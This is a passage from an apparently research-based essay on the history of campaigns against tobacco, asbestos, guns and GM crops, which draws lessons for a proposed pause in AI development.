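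The 1964 Surgeon General's report had little effect on how much Americans smoked. The historian Sarah Milov told Marketplace (2019) that smoking dipped slightly and recovered by the following year. In 1965 Congress required a label warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The same law also protected the companies, because it stopped states and federal agencies from requiring any other health warning on the pack. Cigarette makers gave up very little despite plenty of evidence against them, whereas makers of leaded petrol had survived for decades because hardly anyone outside the industry was collecting evidence.

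### From smokers to bystanders

Warning labels left the decision to the smoker, and many Americans thought it should stay there. In the 1970s campaigners shifted their focus to non-smokers, who had not chosen the risk. Clara Gouin started the Group Against Smoking Pollution (GASP) in 1970, and local groups with the same name soon appeared elsewhere. At a conference in New York in 1975, a campaign lawyer compared non-smokers to black Americans and women who had gone to court for their rights. Bunk's *Nonsmokers, Unite!*, an excerpt from Milov's history of the cigarette, adds that these mostly white, middle-class activists rarely considered how smoking limits affected poorer people, who depended more on public places.

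The American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation's *2026 Message from the President and CEO* (2026) concedes that in the 1970s and 1980s there was no strong evidence that other people's smoke was more than a nuisance. That was enough to start a campaign, because anyone in a smoky restaurant could notice the nuisance and non-smokers were a majority. Bayer and Colgrove (2002), in *Science, politics, and ideology in the campaign against environmental tobacco smoke*, argue that health campaigners also wanted to make smoking less acceptable so that fewer people would smoke, but that Americans disliked rules that protected adults from themselves.

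California's activists lost two ballot votes on a statewide smoking law, in 1978 and 1980. The industry spent more than $10 million on the two contests, according to Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights' *Pivotal Events in Smokefree Movement History*. Berkeley had already passed a local rule in 1977, and from 1981 the activists concentrated on cities and counties, where the companies had less influence. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions on Public Health* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) reports that 3,292 American municipalities, including 706 in California, had restrictions on smoking in some public places or workplaces by 2001.

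The bystander argument suits an AI pause well, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in what AI companies build. The local strategy is harder to copy, because a city cannot protect its residents from a model trained elsewhere the way it can protect them from smoke in its own restaurants.

### Hirayama's study and the industry's reply

In January 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women married to heavy smokers had up to twice the usual risk of lung cancer. The comparison is a ratio:

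relative risk = lung cancer death rate among smokers' wives ÷ rate among non-smokers' wives

The tobacco industry commissioned a critique of Hirayama's work from another epidemiologist and publicised it in advertisements that reached about 80% of Americans. Ong and Glantz, in *Hirayama's work has stood the test of time*, quote an internal memo from the same year recording that the industry's own scientists thought Hirayama was right. The advertisements backfired, because other epidemiologists wanted to know who was correct and had produced 13 studies by 1986. That year the Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer, and that separating smokers from non-smokers in the same air space does not fully protect non-smokers. The second conclusion strengthened the case for banning smoking indoors altogether instead of relying on non-smoking sections.

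The companies still hoped to discredit Hirayama with a Japanese study of their own. *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study* (Hong and Bero, 2002) reconstructed the plan from documents that companies had to produce in lawsuits. A scientist at British American Tobacco would direct the work behind the scenes, an industry law firm would manage it, and Japanese researchers would appear as the investigators. The final paper named one author, an industry consultant, and disclosed that tobacco companies had paid for the research but not that they had helped run it.

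The study was about a real weakness in Hirayama's method. Some women falsely say they have never smoked, and smokers tend to marry smokers. Suppose 5% of the "non-smoking" wives of smokers secretly smoke, compared with 1% of the other "non-smoking" wives, and smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by ten. Smokers' wives would then seem to have about a third more lung cancer even if second-hand smoke were harmless. In the industry's study, urine tests indicated that 22 of 106 women had falsely claimed never to have smoked.

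*Passive smoking*, a 1986 assessment, put the increase in risk at 20–50%, well below Hirayama's figure, and warned that false answers might exaggerate it. It also noted that the true effect may be larger than it looks, because nearly everyone breathes some smoke, including people in the comparison group. Several independent scientific bodies later reviewed the evidence and agreed with Hirayama that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer, though he probably got the size of the risk wrong.

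### State laws that cancelled city rules

The industry had beaten campaigners in statewide contests but was losing to them in cities, so from the mid-1980s it lobbied states to preempt local smoking rules. Other groups usually made the public case for it, saying restaurants and bars in different towns needed a "level playing field". Companies privately worried that strong rules would make smoking less acceptable and reduce sales. Many states combined preemption with a weak statewide law with many exemptions, so legislators could say they had acted on smoking while stopping cities from doing more.

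At the end of 2001, according to Mowery and colleagues, 18 states preempted local smoking rules for government offices, private workplaces or restaurants. Those states had an average of 35 local smoking rules each, compared with 81 in other states, but the numbers varied so much between states that the gap could be due to chance. Stronger evidence comes from Oregon, which let existing local rules stand but blocked new ones. Nonsmoking bar and restaurant workers in towns that could not pass rules had more of a tobacco carcinogen in their bodies than those in towns that already had them.

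Campaigners learned to insist that any state smoking law explicitly let cities pass stricter rules. They also sought to repeal preemption, the state provisions that barred cities from doing so. Delaware became the first state to repeal such a provision in 2002, eight others followed at least in part, and 12 states still preempted local rules at the end of 2011. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Illinois, two localities passed smoke-free workplace rules while preemption was in force and 27 did so after it ended. In Louisiana, the number rose from none to 21. Some of this increase may reflect a shift in public opinion that also led to the repeals, but the cities could not have acted on it earlier.

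Preemption has also spread to other tobacco rules. By 2022, 26 states restricted what local governments could do about the minimum age for buying tobacco, up from 19, according to *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US*. Local victories were valuable, but campaigners had to keep defending them at the state level.

### The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control

Governments adopted a world treaty, the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, in May 2003, and it came into force in February 2005. By 2019 it bound 181 countries. The United States signed but never ratified it. Members must put health warnings on at least 30% of the main sides of a pack, protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces and public places, and ban tobacco advertising as far as their constitutions allow. They also commit to act against smuggling and sales to minors, and the treaty encourages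 them to raise tobacco taxes. It does not require anyone to stop making or selling cigarettes.

Article 5.3 requires members to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when they need to in order to regulate them, to do so openly, and to refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements. The ozone treaty, by contrast, depended on cooperation with industry, and DuPont's support helped bring it about. DuPont could profit from CFC substitutes, whereas most tobacco companies earned their profits from cigarettes. The article is awkward to apply in China, where the state owns most of the tobacco industry and so profits from the smoking it is supposed to reduce.

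Researchers disagree about whether the treaty reduced smoking. Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, collected figures for 71 countries that account for over 95% of the world's cigarettes. World consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, so they tested whether it fell faster after 2003. It did not. They also predicted each country's consumption from its economy, politics and tobacco industry, and compared the prediction with what people actually smoked:

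effect = actual cigarettes per adult − predicted cigarettes per adult

By 2013, adults in rich countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while adults in poor and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more. The researchers suggest that rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries, and that tobacco companies may have moved their marketing there as richer countries tightened their rules. If so, the treaty may have shifted some smoking from richer countries to poorer ones.

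Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, reached a more favourable result. They estimated that ten years after countries ratified the treaty, there were 24 million fewer smokers under 25 than earlier trends implied, a fall of 15.5%. They also estimated that another two million people aged 45–59 had quit.

| | Hoffman and colleagues | Paraje and colleagues |
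|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Cigarettes per adult | Smokers under 25, and quitting at 45–59 |
| Countries | 71, including China | 170, without China |
| Main starting date | 2003, for all countries | The year each country ratified |
| Earlier trend | From 1970 | Ten years before ratification |
| Data | National figures, without smoothing | Surveys, with modelled estimates filling the gaps |

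Paraje and colleagues fault the 2019 study mainly for its starting date and the long earlier trend. The date cannot explain much of the result, because Hoffman and colleagues repeated their test using each country's own ratification year and still found no faster fall in consumption. Leaving out China did not change their result either. Which smokers a study measures probably matters more. Young people are the most likely to respond to higher prices, and fewer of them may take up smoking while older smokers keep total consumption high.

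The favourable result also relies on modelled estimates, which smooth out the sudden changes this kind of test is meant to detect. Paraje and colleagues acknowledge this, and got similar results from the 65 countries with the most surveys. Even so, the uncertainty range around their figure of 24 million is 0.4 million to 47.6 million. The two studies also differ on where the treaty helped. Paraje and colleagues found the largest gains in the poorest countries, while in rich countries the share of young people who smoked fell more slowly after ratification than before. Since almost every country joined, neither team had a good comparison group, and the treaty's own effect remains uncertain.

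The evidence for particular measures is better. In the 23 countries where tax as a share of a popular brand's price rose by at least ten percentage points, the share of young people who smoked ended up 22% below the earlier trend, compared with 7% elsewhere. These governments may also have done more in other ways, but many other studies have found that higher taxes reduce smoking. The treaty can still achieve little if members do not carry out the effective measures it recommends, and it has no means of forcing them to.

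### Bans for the next generation

A generational ban permanently forbids tobacco sales to anyone born after a fixed date, so that smoking disappears as older smokers quit or die. New Zealand passed the first national one in 2022, but a new government repealed it in 2024 before it took effect.

The Maldives has outlawed smoking for people born in 2007 or later. It had already banned vapes and more than doubled the import duty on cigarettes in late 2024. Legal imports fell by 77.5% in 2025, but a parliamentary committee found that smuggled cigarettes had overtaken them. In July 2026 parliament halved the duty, which should cut the price of a pack from about 250 rufiyaa to 125 (Hameed 2026, *A WHO rate, unseen studies and a U-turn*). The generational ban remains, and the smuggling is weak evidence against it because smokers of every age had turned to the black market after the price rise.

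The United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act became law in April 2026 (Partridge, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*, 2026). From 1 January 2027 shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, so in 2037 a shop will have to turn away a 28-year-old (Department of Health and Social Care, *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers*, 2026). The Act punishes sellers and adults who buy for someone in the banned group, but not people who smoke. Adults can still buy vapes, which are a partial substitute for tobacco; the Maldives has banned them. In October 2026 experts in Vietnam proposed a similar ban for people born from 2010, but it is not law (Tuoi Tre News, *Experts propose lifetime ban on tobacco sales for individuals born from 2010*, 2026).

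The British design avoids a fight with existing smokers, because nobody who can legally buy cigarettes today will lose that right. PauseAI makes much the same case for an AI pause, which would leave current chatbots on sale. But tobacco firms will lose their British customers over several decades, while a pause would immediately stop AI companies from developing the models they expect to profit from.

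### Smoking after sixty years of restriction

Gallup found that about 45% of American adults smoked in 1954 and 12% in 2023. In England the figure is now 10.3%, but smoking still kills around 60,000 people there a year, according to *New year, new smokefree future*, by the British campaign group ASH. Smoking has fallen a lot for an addictive product that had no full substitute and never became illegal. Smoking rules contributed to the decline, as did taxes, advertising limits, public knowledge of the danger, and the price rises that followed the American states' 1998 legal settlement with the industry. Nobody has convincingly separated their effects. The campaigners' clearest contribution was the local rules, which the industry fought hard to prevent and which also helped smokers quit.

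Gradual restriction worked for tobacco because every person who quits, or never starts, reduces the harm. The catastrophe that AI campaigners fear would not shrink in the same way, because if three-quarters of AI companies stopped training stronger models, the rest could still build a dangerous one.

The share of people worldwide who smoke has fallen since 1980, but the number of smokers has risen because the population has grown. There were 720 million smokers in 1980 and almost a billion in 2012, according to *Cigarette consumption estimates for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015*. By 2019 there were 1.1 billion, most of them in poorer countries.

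## Lawsuits over asbestos and cigarettes, 1969–2006

American states won some of their limits on cigarettes by suing the manufacturers, and lawsuits helped drive asbestos out of most American products decades before a ban took hold. A lawsuit can restrain an industry in four ways:

- It raises the cost of the product, because a company that expects to compensate injured people has to recover the money from buyers.
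- It exposes internal documents. In discovery, the stage before trial, each side must hand over papers that bear on the case.
- It can bind a company's conduct, through an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) or through the terms of a settlement.
- It alarms insurers, who may raise their prices or refuse to cover the product.

The effect on cost can be written as a rough sum:

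liability cost per ton = expected claims × average cost per claim ÷ tons sold

Suppose a company sells 100,000 tons of asbestos a year at $500 a ton, and expects each year's sales to lead to 200 claims costing $100,000 each. To cover them, it would need to charge another $200 a ton, and some buyers would switch to other materials. But the claims may take 30 years to arrive, and if the company can earn 5% a year on its money until then, it needs to set aside only about $46 a ton today. Managers who expect to retire before then may not set aside even that.

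### Clarence Borel and the duty to warn

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He testified that he blew dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls" at the end of the day, and that the men believed the dust dissolved in their lungs. Workers' compensation laws generally stop American employees from suing their employers, so in October 1969 Borel sued 11 manufacturers of the insulation. He died before the trial. A jury set the damages at $79,436, and the Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). Gelman calls it the case that opened the modern era of asbestos litigation.

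The judges accepted that asbestos insulation might be useful enough to justify selling it. But they held that a worker has a right to decide whether to take the risk, which he cannot do without a warning. They also expected a manufacturer to know what an expert would know, by following the research and testing its own products. Doctors had widely accepted the danger of asbestosis by the mid-1930s, and a 1965 study by Selikoff's team found signs of the disease in almost half of 1,522 insulation workers. Throughout Borel's career, no manufacturer warned the men who installed its insulation or tested how the dust affected them.

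Borel had handled many companies' products over 33 years, and nobody could tell which fibres had made him ill. The court allowed the jury to hold the six remaining manufacturers "jointly and severally" liable, so his widow could collect the whole balance from any of them. Without this rule, each company could have avoided liability by blaming the others.

The duty to warn is a limited restraint on companies. A company can meet it by printing a warning and keep selling the product. The duty also covers only dangers that the company could have foreseen. In 1991 California's Supreme Court ruled six to one that an asbestos manufacturer could defend itself by showing that scientists had not known of the risk at the time (Los Angeles Times, *Makers of Hazardous Products Get Legal Shield*, 1991). Someone usually has to be hurt before anyone can sue for damages, so the duty is a poor tool for preventing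 a catastrophe.

### The Simpson papers

Ron Motley, a lawyer in South Carolina, was losing asbestos cases in the 1970s because the companies persuaded juries that they had only recently learned of the danger. In 1978 he found a list of evidence from another worker's lawsuit in a public court file in Newark. The list led him to a carton of papers that had belonged to Sumner Simpson, a former president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan. In a 1935 letter to a lawyer at another company, Simpson had written that "the less said about asbestos", the better off they were.

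According to a 1978 news story reproduced by Common Dreams (2024), a judge who reviewed the papers found that the asbestos industry had made a "conscious effort" in the 1930s to play down the danger because it feared lawsuits. The judge also noted that Raybestos-Manhattan and Johns-Manville had editorial control over research they paid for, much as Ethyl had over the Bureau of Mines' study of leaded petrol.

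Motley gave copies to other lawyers and a newspaper reporter, and a member of Congress soon had them too. *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019), a Reuters investigation in Claims Journal, reports that as a result, Congress held hearings, workers won more of their cases, and a bill the industry had been lobbying for never advanced. The bill would have made the government pay some of the claims.

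Reuters doubts that a lawyer could do the same today. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld a protective order, which forbids the parties to share what they learn in discovery, and companies then began requesting such orders routinely. Since 2000, federal rules have kept most discovery material out of public court files. Among 115 of the largest mass torts of the previous 20 years (many injury claims against the same companies over the same product), judges had sealed health and safety information in about half. Al Cortese, who lobbied for the companies, argues that their files are private and that regulators can demand whatever they need. His argument is reasonable only where regulators have that power and use it.

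### Johns-Manville's bankruptcy

Early asbestos cases were expensive and risky for the lawyers who brought them, because each one needed scientific evidence and a link to a particular company's product. According to RAND, an American research institute, law firms had solved this problem by the mid-1980s by filing hundreds of claims together and offering to settle them as a group. Companies often paid for the weak claims to get rid of the strong ones. Law firms then organised health screenings near workplaces to find more claimants.

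Johns-Manville, the largest producer of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It could still pay its debts but expected a huge number of future claims. Under a plan a court confirmed in 1988, the company put 80% of its stock and other assets, together worth over $3 billion, into a trust for victims. In return, the court barred victims from suing the company itself, which stayed in business.

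The plan allowed for 50,000–100,000 future claims, and the trust promised to pay every claim in full. Within two years it was in danger of running out of money, and it later cut payments to 10% of each claim's value. By 2001 its consultants were predicting at least 1.5 million more claims, and that year it cut payments to 5%.

At least 73 companies with substantial asbestos claims against them had gone bankrupt by mid-2004, more than half of them since 2000. Some tried to protect their assets first. Raybestos-Manhattan's successor moved its two profitable divisions into a new company without the asbestos debts, but judges ruled that the new company had inherited those debts.

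The economist Michelle White writes that asbestos has involved more plaintiffs, more defendants and higher costs than any other injury litigation in American history. Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005), in *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, counted about 730,000 claimants and at least 8,400 defendants by the end of 2002. Companies and insurers had spent more than $70 billion, of which the injured received less than half:

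| Recipient | Share | Approximate sum |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 42% | $29 billion |
| Defendants' lawyers and other defence costs | 31% | $22 billion |
| Claimants' lawyers and related costs | 27% | $19 billion |

Carroll and colleagues also doubt that the later suits deterred much bad conduct. As the original manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers sued companies with a weaker connection to asbestos, until 75 of 83 American industries had at least one defendant. Business leaders who think their company's behaviour has little effect on whether it is sued have no reason to change that behaviour.

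From the mid-1980s, insurers commonly excluded asbestos from new business policies. By the early 2000s, they had paid about $22 billion on American asbestos claims, according to the American Academy of Actuaries (2003). Companies' older policies were often too small to cover their asbestos liabilities. RAND's figures for the six largest bankruptcies of 2000–2002 imply that the available insurance covered only about a third of recorded asbestos liabilities.

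### How much of the decline lawsuits explain

American companies used 803,000 tons of asbestos in 1973 and 820 tons in 2010, a fall of 99.9%, even though the courts had struck down the only general ban. By 2025 they were using about 50 tons a year. The US Geological Survey's *Asbestos* (2026) attributes the decline to "health and liability issues", which led manufacturers to adopt other materials.

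Lawsuits cannot have started the decline in American asbestos use. Use peaked in the year of the *Borel* ruling, before the large awards, and the government had just begun to limit asbestos dust in workplaces. British use fell almost as steeply over the next two decades without a comparable wave of lawsuits. Liability probably explains more of the last stage of the American decline, when companies gave up uses that were still legal.

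Since 2015 at the latest, only chlorine makers have continued to use raw asbestos in the United States. They keep it inside their own plants instead of selling it to customers, which leaves few outsiders to sue them. Their use had no end date until the 2024 rule set one. An AI company that trains a powerful model for its own use would be in a similar position, since it would have no customers to bring claims.

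### Why smokers lost for forty years

The first smoker sued the tobacco industry in 1954, and for over 40 years the industry boasted that it had never lost a case, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. Smokers had at least three disadvantages compared with asbestos workers.

Smokers who sued had chosen to smoke, and from 1966 every pack carried a warning. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the companies had lobbied to keep the warning weak and had fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the pack. Even the weak label let the companies tell juries that the smoker had known the risk, whereas Borel's widow won her asbestos case because nobody had warned her husband.

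Smokers also had to prove what had caused their own illness. Asbestos is the only known cause of mesothelioma, but lung cancer has several causes, so cigarette companies could search a smoker's job and family history for one other than smoking.

Finally, the companies were willing to spend far more than any smoker's lawyer. In 1988 a jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker who had died of lung cancer. The companies appealed, higher courts ordered a new trial, and the family dropped the case in 1992, nine years after filing it.

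### The states sue for their own costs

In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco companies to recover what the state had spent on treating poor people with smoking-related diseases. Other states followed. These lawsuits avoided the argument about personal choice, because the states were suing over their own costs and not on behalf of people who had chosen to smoke.

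It also made causation easier to prove. A state did not need to know which patients would have stayed healthy without cigarettes. It could estimate the total from statistics, and a simple version of the calculation is:

share of costs due to smoking = p × (r − 1) ÷ [1 + p × (r − 1)]

Here p is the share of patients who smoke, and r is the average cost of treating a smoker divided by that of treating a non-smoker. If 25% of patients smoke and each costs 1.4 times as much to treat as a non-smoker, smoking accounts for about 9% of spending. A state with a $1 billion medical bill could then claim about $91 million.

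Many states hired private lawyers who would be paid only if they won, which reduced the companies' financial advantage. Motley, who had found the Simpson papers, represented many of these states.

In April 1994, the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Later that year, newspapers and the tobacco researcher Stanton Glantz received thousands of pages that a former paralegal had secretly copied from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. In one memo from 1963, the company's top lawyer had called nicotine addictive. A case that Minnesota began in 1994 then forced the companies to make millions more pages public. These papers became important evidence in later lawsuits. Bommasani and colleagues point out that courts made this information public only after decades of deaths, some of which earlier disclosure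 might have prevented.

### The settlement of 1998

By November 1998 more than 40 states had sued, seeking both money and court orders, according to the opening of the *Master Settlement Agreement* that ended most of the cases. Four states had already settled separately. The other 46, with the District of Columbia and five territories, signed with the four largest cigarette makers in what Duke University Libraries' *Tobaccoland* describes as the largest civil settlement in American history. The companies agreed to:

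- make yearly payments to the states for ever, with base payments of more than $204 billion due by 2025;
- pay for a $250 million foundation and a $1.45 billion public education fund;
- stop aiming advertising at minors and stop using cartoons in it;
- give up billboards, advertisements on public transport and branded merchandise;
- release many millions of internal documents.

About 40 smaller companies joined the settlement later, according to Truth Initiative's *Master Settlement Agreement*. Unlike the code on infant formula, its terms were enforceable in court. But the companies could still advertise in magazines, put small signs outside shops, and use human figures such as the Marlboro cowboy, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA)*. They could also make and sell as many cigarettes as before.

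The companies passed much of the cost on to smokers, raising the price by 45 cents a pack within days. The increase acted like a tax rise and may have reduced smoking more than the advertising rules did.

However, the agreement also gave the states a reason to want cigarette sales to continue. It includes a "volume adjustment", which works roughly like this:

payment = base payment × cigarettes shipped ÷ cigarettes shipped in 1997

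If cigarette sales halve, the states lose about half of their settlement payments. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond to appeal a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. More than 30 attorneys general asked the court to accept a smaller bond, and the judge reduced it. Officials who had sued the company five years earlier were now helping to protect its finances. A settlement that gave governments a share of AI companies' revenue could create the same conflict of interest.

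Individual smokers kept the right to sue, but very few do. In *Bullock v. Philip Morris*, a Los Angeles jury calculated that only one in 28,000 Californians with a tobacco-related disease goes to court. It multiplied a typical award of $1 million by 28,000 and ordered the company to pay $28 billion in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $28 million. The jury's calculation shows that liability can fall far short of the harm a product does, even when injured people can win, because so few of them sue.

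### The racketeering judgment

The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law written to fight organised crime, accusing them of a decades-long conspiracy to deceive the public. It wanted them to give up $280 billion in past profits. In 2005 an appeals court rejected that demand, ruling that the part of the law the government had relied on allows only orders that prevent future violations.

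Judge Gladys Kessler found in 2006 that the cigarette companies had broken the law. She ordered them to publish corrections on five subjects, including the addictiveness of nicotine, the false promise of "light" cigarettes and the danger of second-hand smoke. The companies appealed repeatedly over the wording. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* records that the first corrections appeared on television and in newspapers in November 2017, 18 years after the government filed the case. AI systems can change greatly in a few months, so an order that took even close to 18 years would probably come too late.

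### Gun makers win immunity

American cities tried to repeat the states' success by suing gun makers. New Orleans and Chicago sued in late 1998, and more than 30 cities and counties eventually did the same. They wanted the companies to pay for policing and medical care, and accused them of unsafe designs and of supplying dealers who sold to criminals. Many judges dismissed the suits, partly because a criminal's decision to shoot came between the manufacturer's actions and the injury. But some suits survived dismissal, and even weak ones were costly to defend against.

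In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, one of the largest gun makers, agreed with the federal government and several cities to fit safety locks and control its dealers more strictly. Gun owners boycotted the company, which badly hurt its sales, and no other large manufacturer made a similar agreement. The industry and its supporters asked legislators for protection. Many states blocked their own cities from suing, and in 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns and required courts to dismiss those already under way.

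Asbestos companies had wanted relief from Congress for decades, but none of the bills to reform asbestos claims had become law by 2005. Carroll and colleagues count at least 15 since the 1970s. Tobacco companies also failed in 1998 to get a law limiting their liability in exchange for tighter regulation. Gun makers had the support of millions of politically active customers, while asbestos and tobacco companies had a documented record of deceit. Companies that develop AI already face lawsuits, and a legislature could end those too.

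The 2005 law has exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly break laws on the sale or marketing of guns. Families of people murdered at Sandy Hook school in 2012 used this exception to sue Remington over how it had advertised the rifle used in the shooting. Remington went bankrupt during the case, and in 2022 its insurers agreed to pay the families $73 million.

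## Genetically modified crops in Europe, 1996–2006

By 1999, opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops had driven a profitable new technology out of most of Europe's food, even though they could not point to anyone the crops had injured. The lawsuits over asbestos and cigarettes, by contrast, depended on people who were already ill.

Scientists make a GM crop by altering a plant's genes in the laboratory, often by adding one from another species. The first GM crops on sale helped farmers but offered shoppers almost nothing. Monsanto, an American company, sold soybeans that survived its own weedkiller, so farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. The Swiss firm Ciba-Geigy and a small Californian rival, Mycogen, sold maize that resisted corn borers, an insect pest. The Los Angeles Times' *Monsanto’s Faith in Biotech Begins to Pay Off* (1996) described that year as the industry's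 true commercial beginning. World sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, by Harrison's figures, and Monsanto was worth more than $25 billion.

European officials sided with the companies at first. Tiberghien and Papic write that parts of the European Commission had treated biotechnology as an economic priority since the early 1980s. The EU authorised nine GM crop products between 1994 and 1998, according to the US Trade Representative's *Timeline for WTO Case on Biotechnology* (2006).

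### Mad cow disease and the first shipments

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", after years of assurances that beef was safe. Two weeks later the EU cleared Monsanto's soybean for import. BSE made official assurances about food much harder to believe, though it has nothing to do with genetic modification. That April, Ciba's maize fell short in its first EU vote, winning only a simple majority. BioCentury's *'Mad Cow' fallout hits corn* (1996) blamed BSE.

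The first American shipments of GM crops reached Europe in late 1996, though Harrison dates their arrival to the same month as the BSE crisis. The GM soybeans came mixed with ordinary ones, and soybeans go into hundreds of foods, such as bread, margarine and chocolate, so shoppers could not easily avoid them. In February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Within three days, press coverage had moved on to eugenics and designer babies (Gaskell, *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, 2000).

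Harrison calls all three "trigger events", the activist Bill Moyer's term for shocking, widely reported incidents that make the public see a problem. BSE and Dolly had no logical connection with GM food. BSE probably mattered mainly because it damaged trust. In *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?*, Bonny (2003) adds two French scandals, over asbestos and HIV-contaminated blood. Together they led people to think that companies and officials would ignore a health risk to protect their own interests.

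But the movement began before mad cow disease. *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (Schurman and Munro, 2006) traces its origins to the United States in the 1970s, so campaigners had been developing their arguments for about twenty years before European shoppers were ready to listen.

### How far opinion moved

The table gives opposition to GM food in four countries, calculated from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey.

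| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51% | 81% | 76% |
| France | 46% | 65% | 70% |
| Britain | 33% | 53% | 37% |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% | 35% |

The Dutch heard the same news about mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep as the Greeks, but Dutch opinion hardly changed before 1999. These events therefore cannot fully explain the change in Greek opinion. Gaskell suggests that an intensive national campaign may have turned Greeks against genetically modified crops.

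These percentages also make opposition look more common than it was. The survey asked whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Analysts then counted only the "decided public", the roughly half of respondents whose four answers fitted one of three common patterns:

opposition = opponents ÷ (opponents + supporters)

Across the EU in 1996, 20% of all respondents were opponents and 32% were supporters, and opponents made up 39% of those who took a side. In 1999 the figures were 24% and 21%, and opponents' share rose to 53%. Opponents gained only four points among the whole public while supporters lost eleven, so most of the apparent surge in opposition came from supporters who became unsure.

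Support for GM crops was easy to lose because shoppers had little to gain from them. The same people accepted some risk from GM medicines, which they considered useful.

### Why supermarkets gave way

In March 1998 Iceland, a British frozen-food chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, promised to remove GM ingredients from its own-label food. Many in the food industry said nobody could guarantee this, but Iceland had found suppliers, mainly American, who would keep GM and non-GM crops separate, according to Farmers Weekly's *Iceland pledge GM-free food* (1998). Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's made similar promises in 1999. The Independent's *Tesco isolated over policy on GM foods* reported that this left Tesco, the market leader, as the only large chain with no plan to follow. Tesco and the food manufacturer Unilever soon gave way too.

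The supermarkets removed GM products without a majority of customers asking them to. Tesco's survey found that one in four shoppers wanted the products removed, according to Farmers Weekly's *Now Big Guns say No to GM*. Marks & Spencer told a parliamentary inquiry that its customers had demanded the change, then conceded that rather few had. Even fewer had asked for GM food, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*.

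In *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, the sociologist Rachel Schurman (2004) argues that researchers had studied how governments make protest easier or harder but had paid too little attention to such differences between industries. She uses the term "industry opportunity structure" for the economic, organisational and cultural features of an industry that help or hinder a movement trying to change it. She considers these features a primary reason for the European campaign's success.

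Seed companies were a poor target for campaigners because they had invested heavily in GM crops and sold them to farmers, who had reasons to like them. Supermarkets sold directly to worried shoppers, and much of what they sold carried their own name. Levidow and Bijman (2002) explain in *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry* that own-brand labels made retailers more vulnerable, because a scare about one product could damage trust in the rest.

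Dropping GM ingredients also cost supermarkets little. Just over 150 of Tesco's 20,000 own-label products contained GM soya or maize, and ordinary crops were an obvious substitute. Large retailers from several countries formed a consortium to buy non-GM grain, and most charged shoppers nothing extra. Sainsbury's even dropped a GM tomato paste that it had labelled clearly and sold cheaply without public criticism, a decision that had little to do with the paste's merits and was meant to protect the Sainsbury's brand.

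The withdrawal was incomplete because most soya and maize goes into animal feed, which was harder to replace. Many Europeans therefore kept eating meat from animals raised on GM grain.

Schurman and Munro (2009) report in *Targeting capital* that a similar movement in the United States had a negligible effect. They attribute the difference partly to how the European and American food industries were organised. Gaskell points to timing, since American regulators had settled their rules and farmers had planted millions of acres before the controversy began.

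### The moratorium of June 1999

Governments had started to act before most supermarkets did. Austria banned a GM maize in February 1997 although the EU had already approved it, and the Commission declined to challenge the ban. Mann (1999) reported for Reuters that the EU's scientific advisers found no new evidence to support Austria's decision. Luxembourg and France also imposed restrictions. Activists destroyed experimental crops, often in secret, which made research more expensive. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

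In June 1999 the EU's environment ministers met in Luxembourg to revise the approval rules. Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would have new authorisations suspended until the EU had full rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Europaudvalget's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a Danish parliamentary paper, records that seven other governments promised not to authorise a product until it was shown to do no harm. This was the opposite of Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol, which let sales continue until someone proved harm. Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither declaration.

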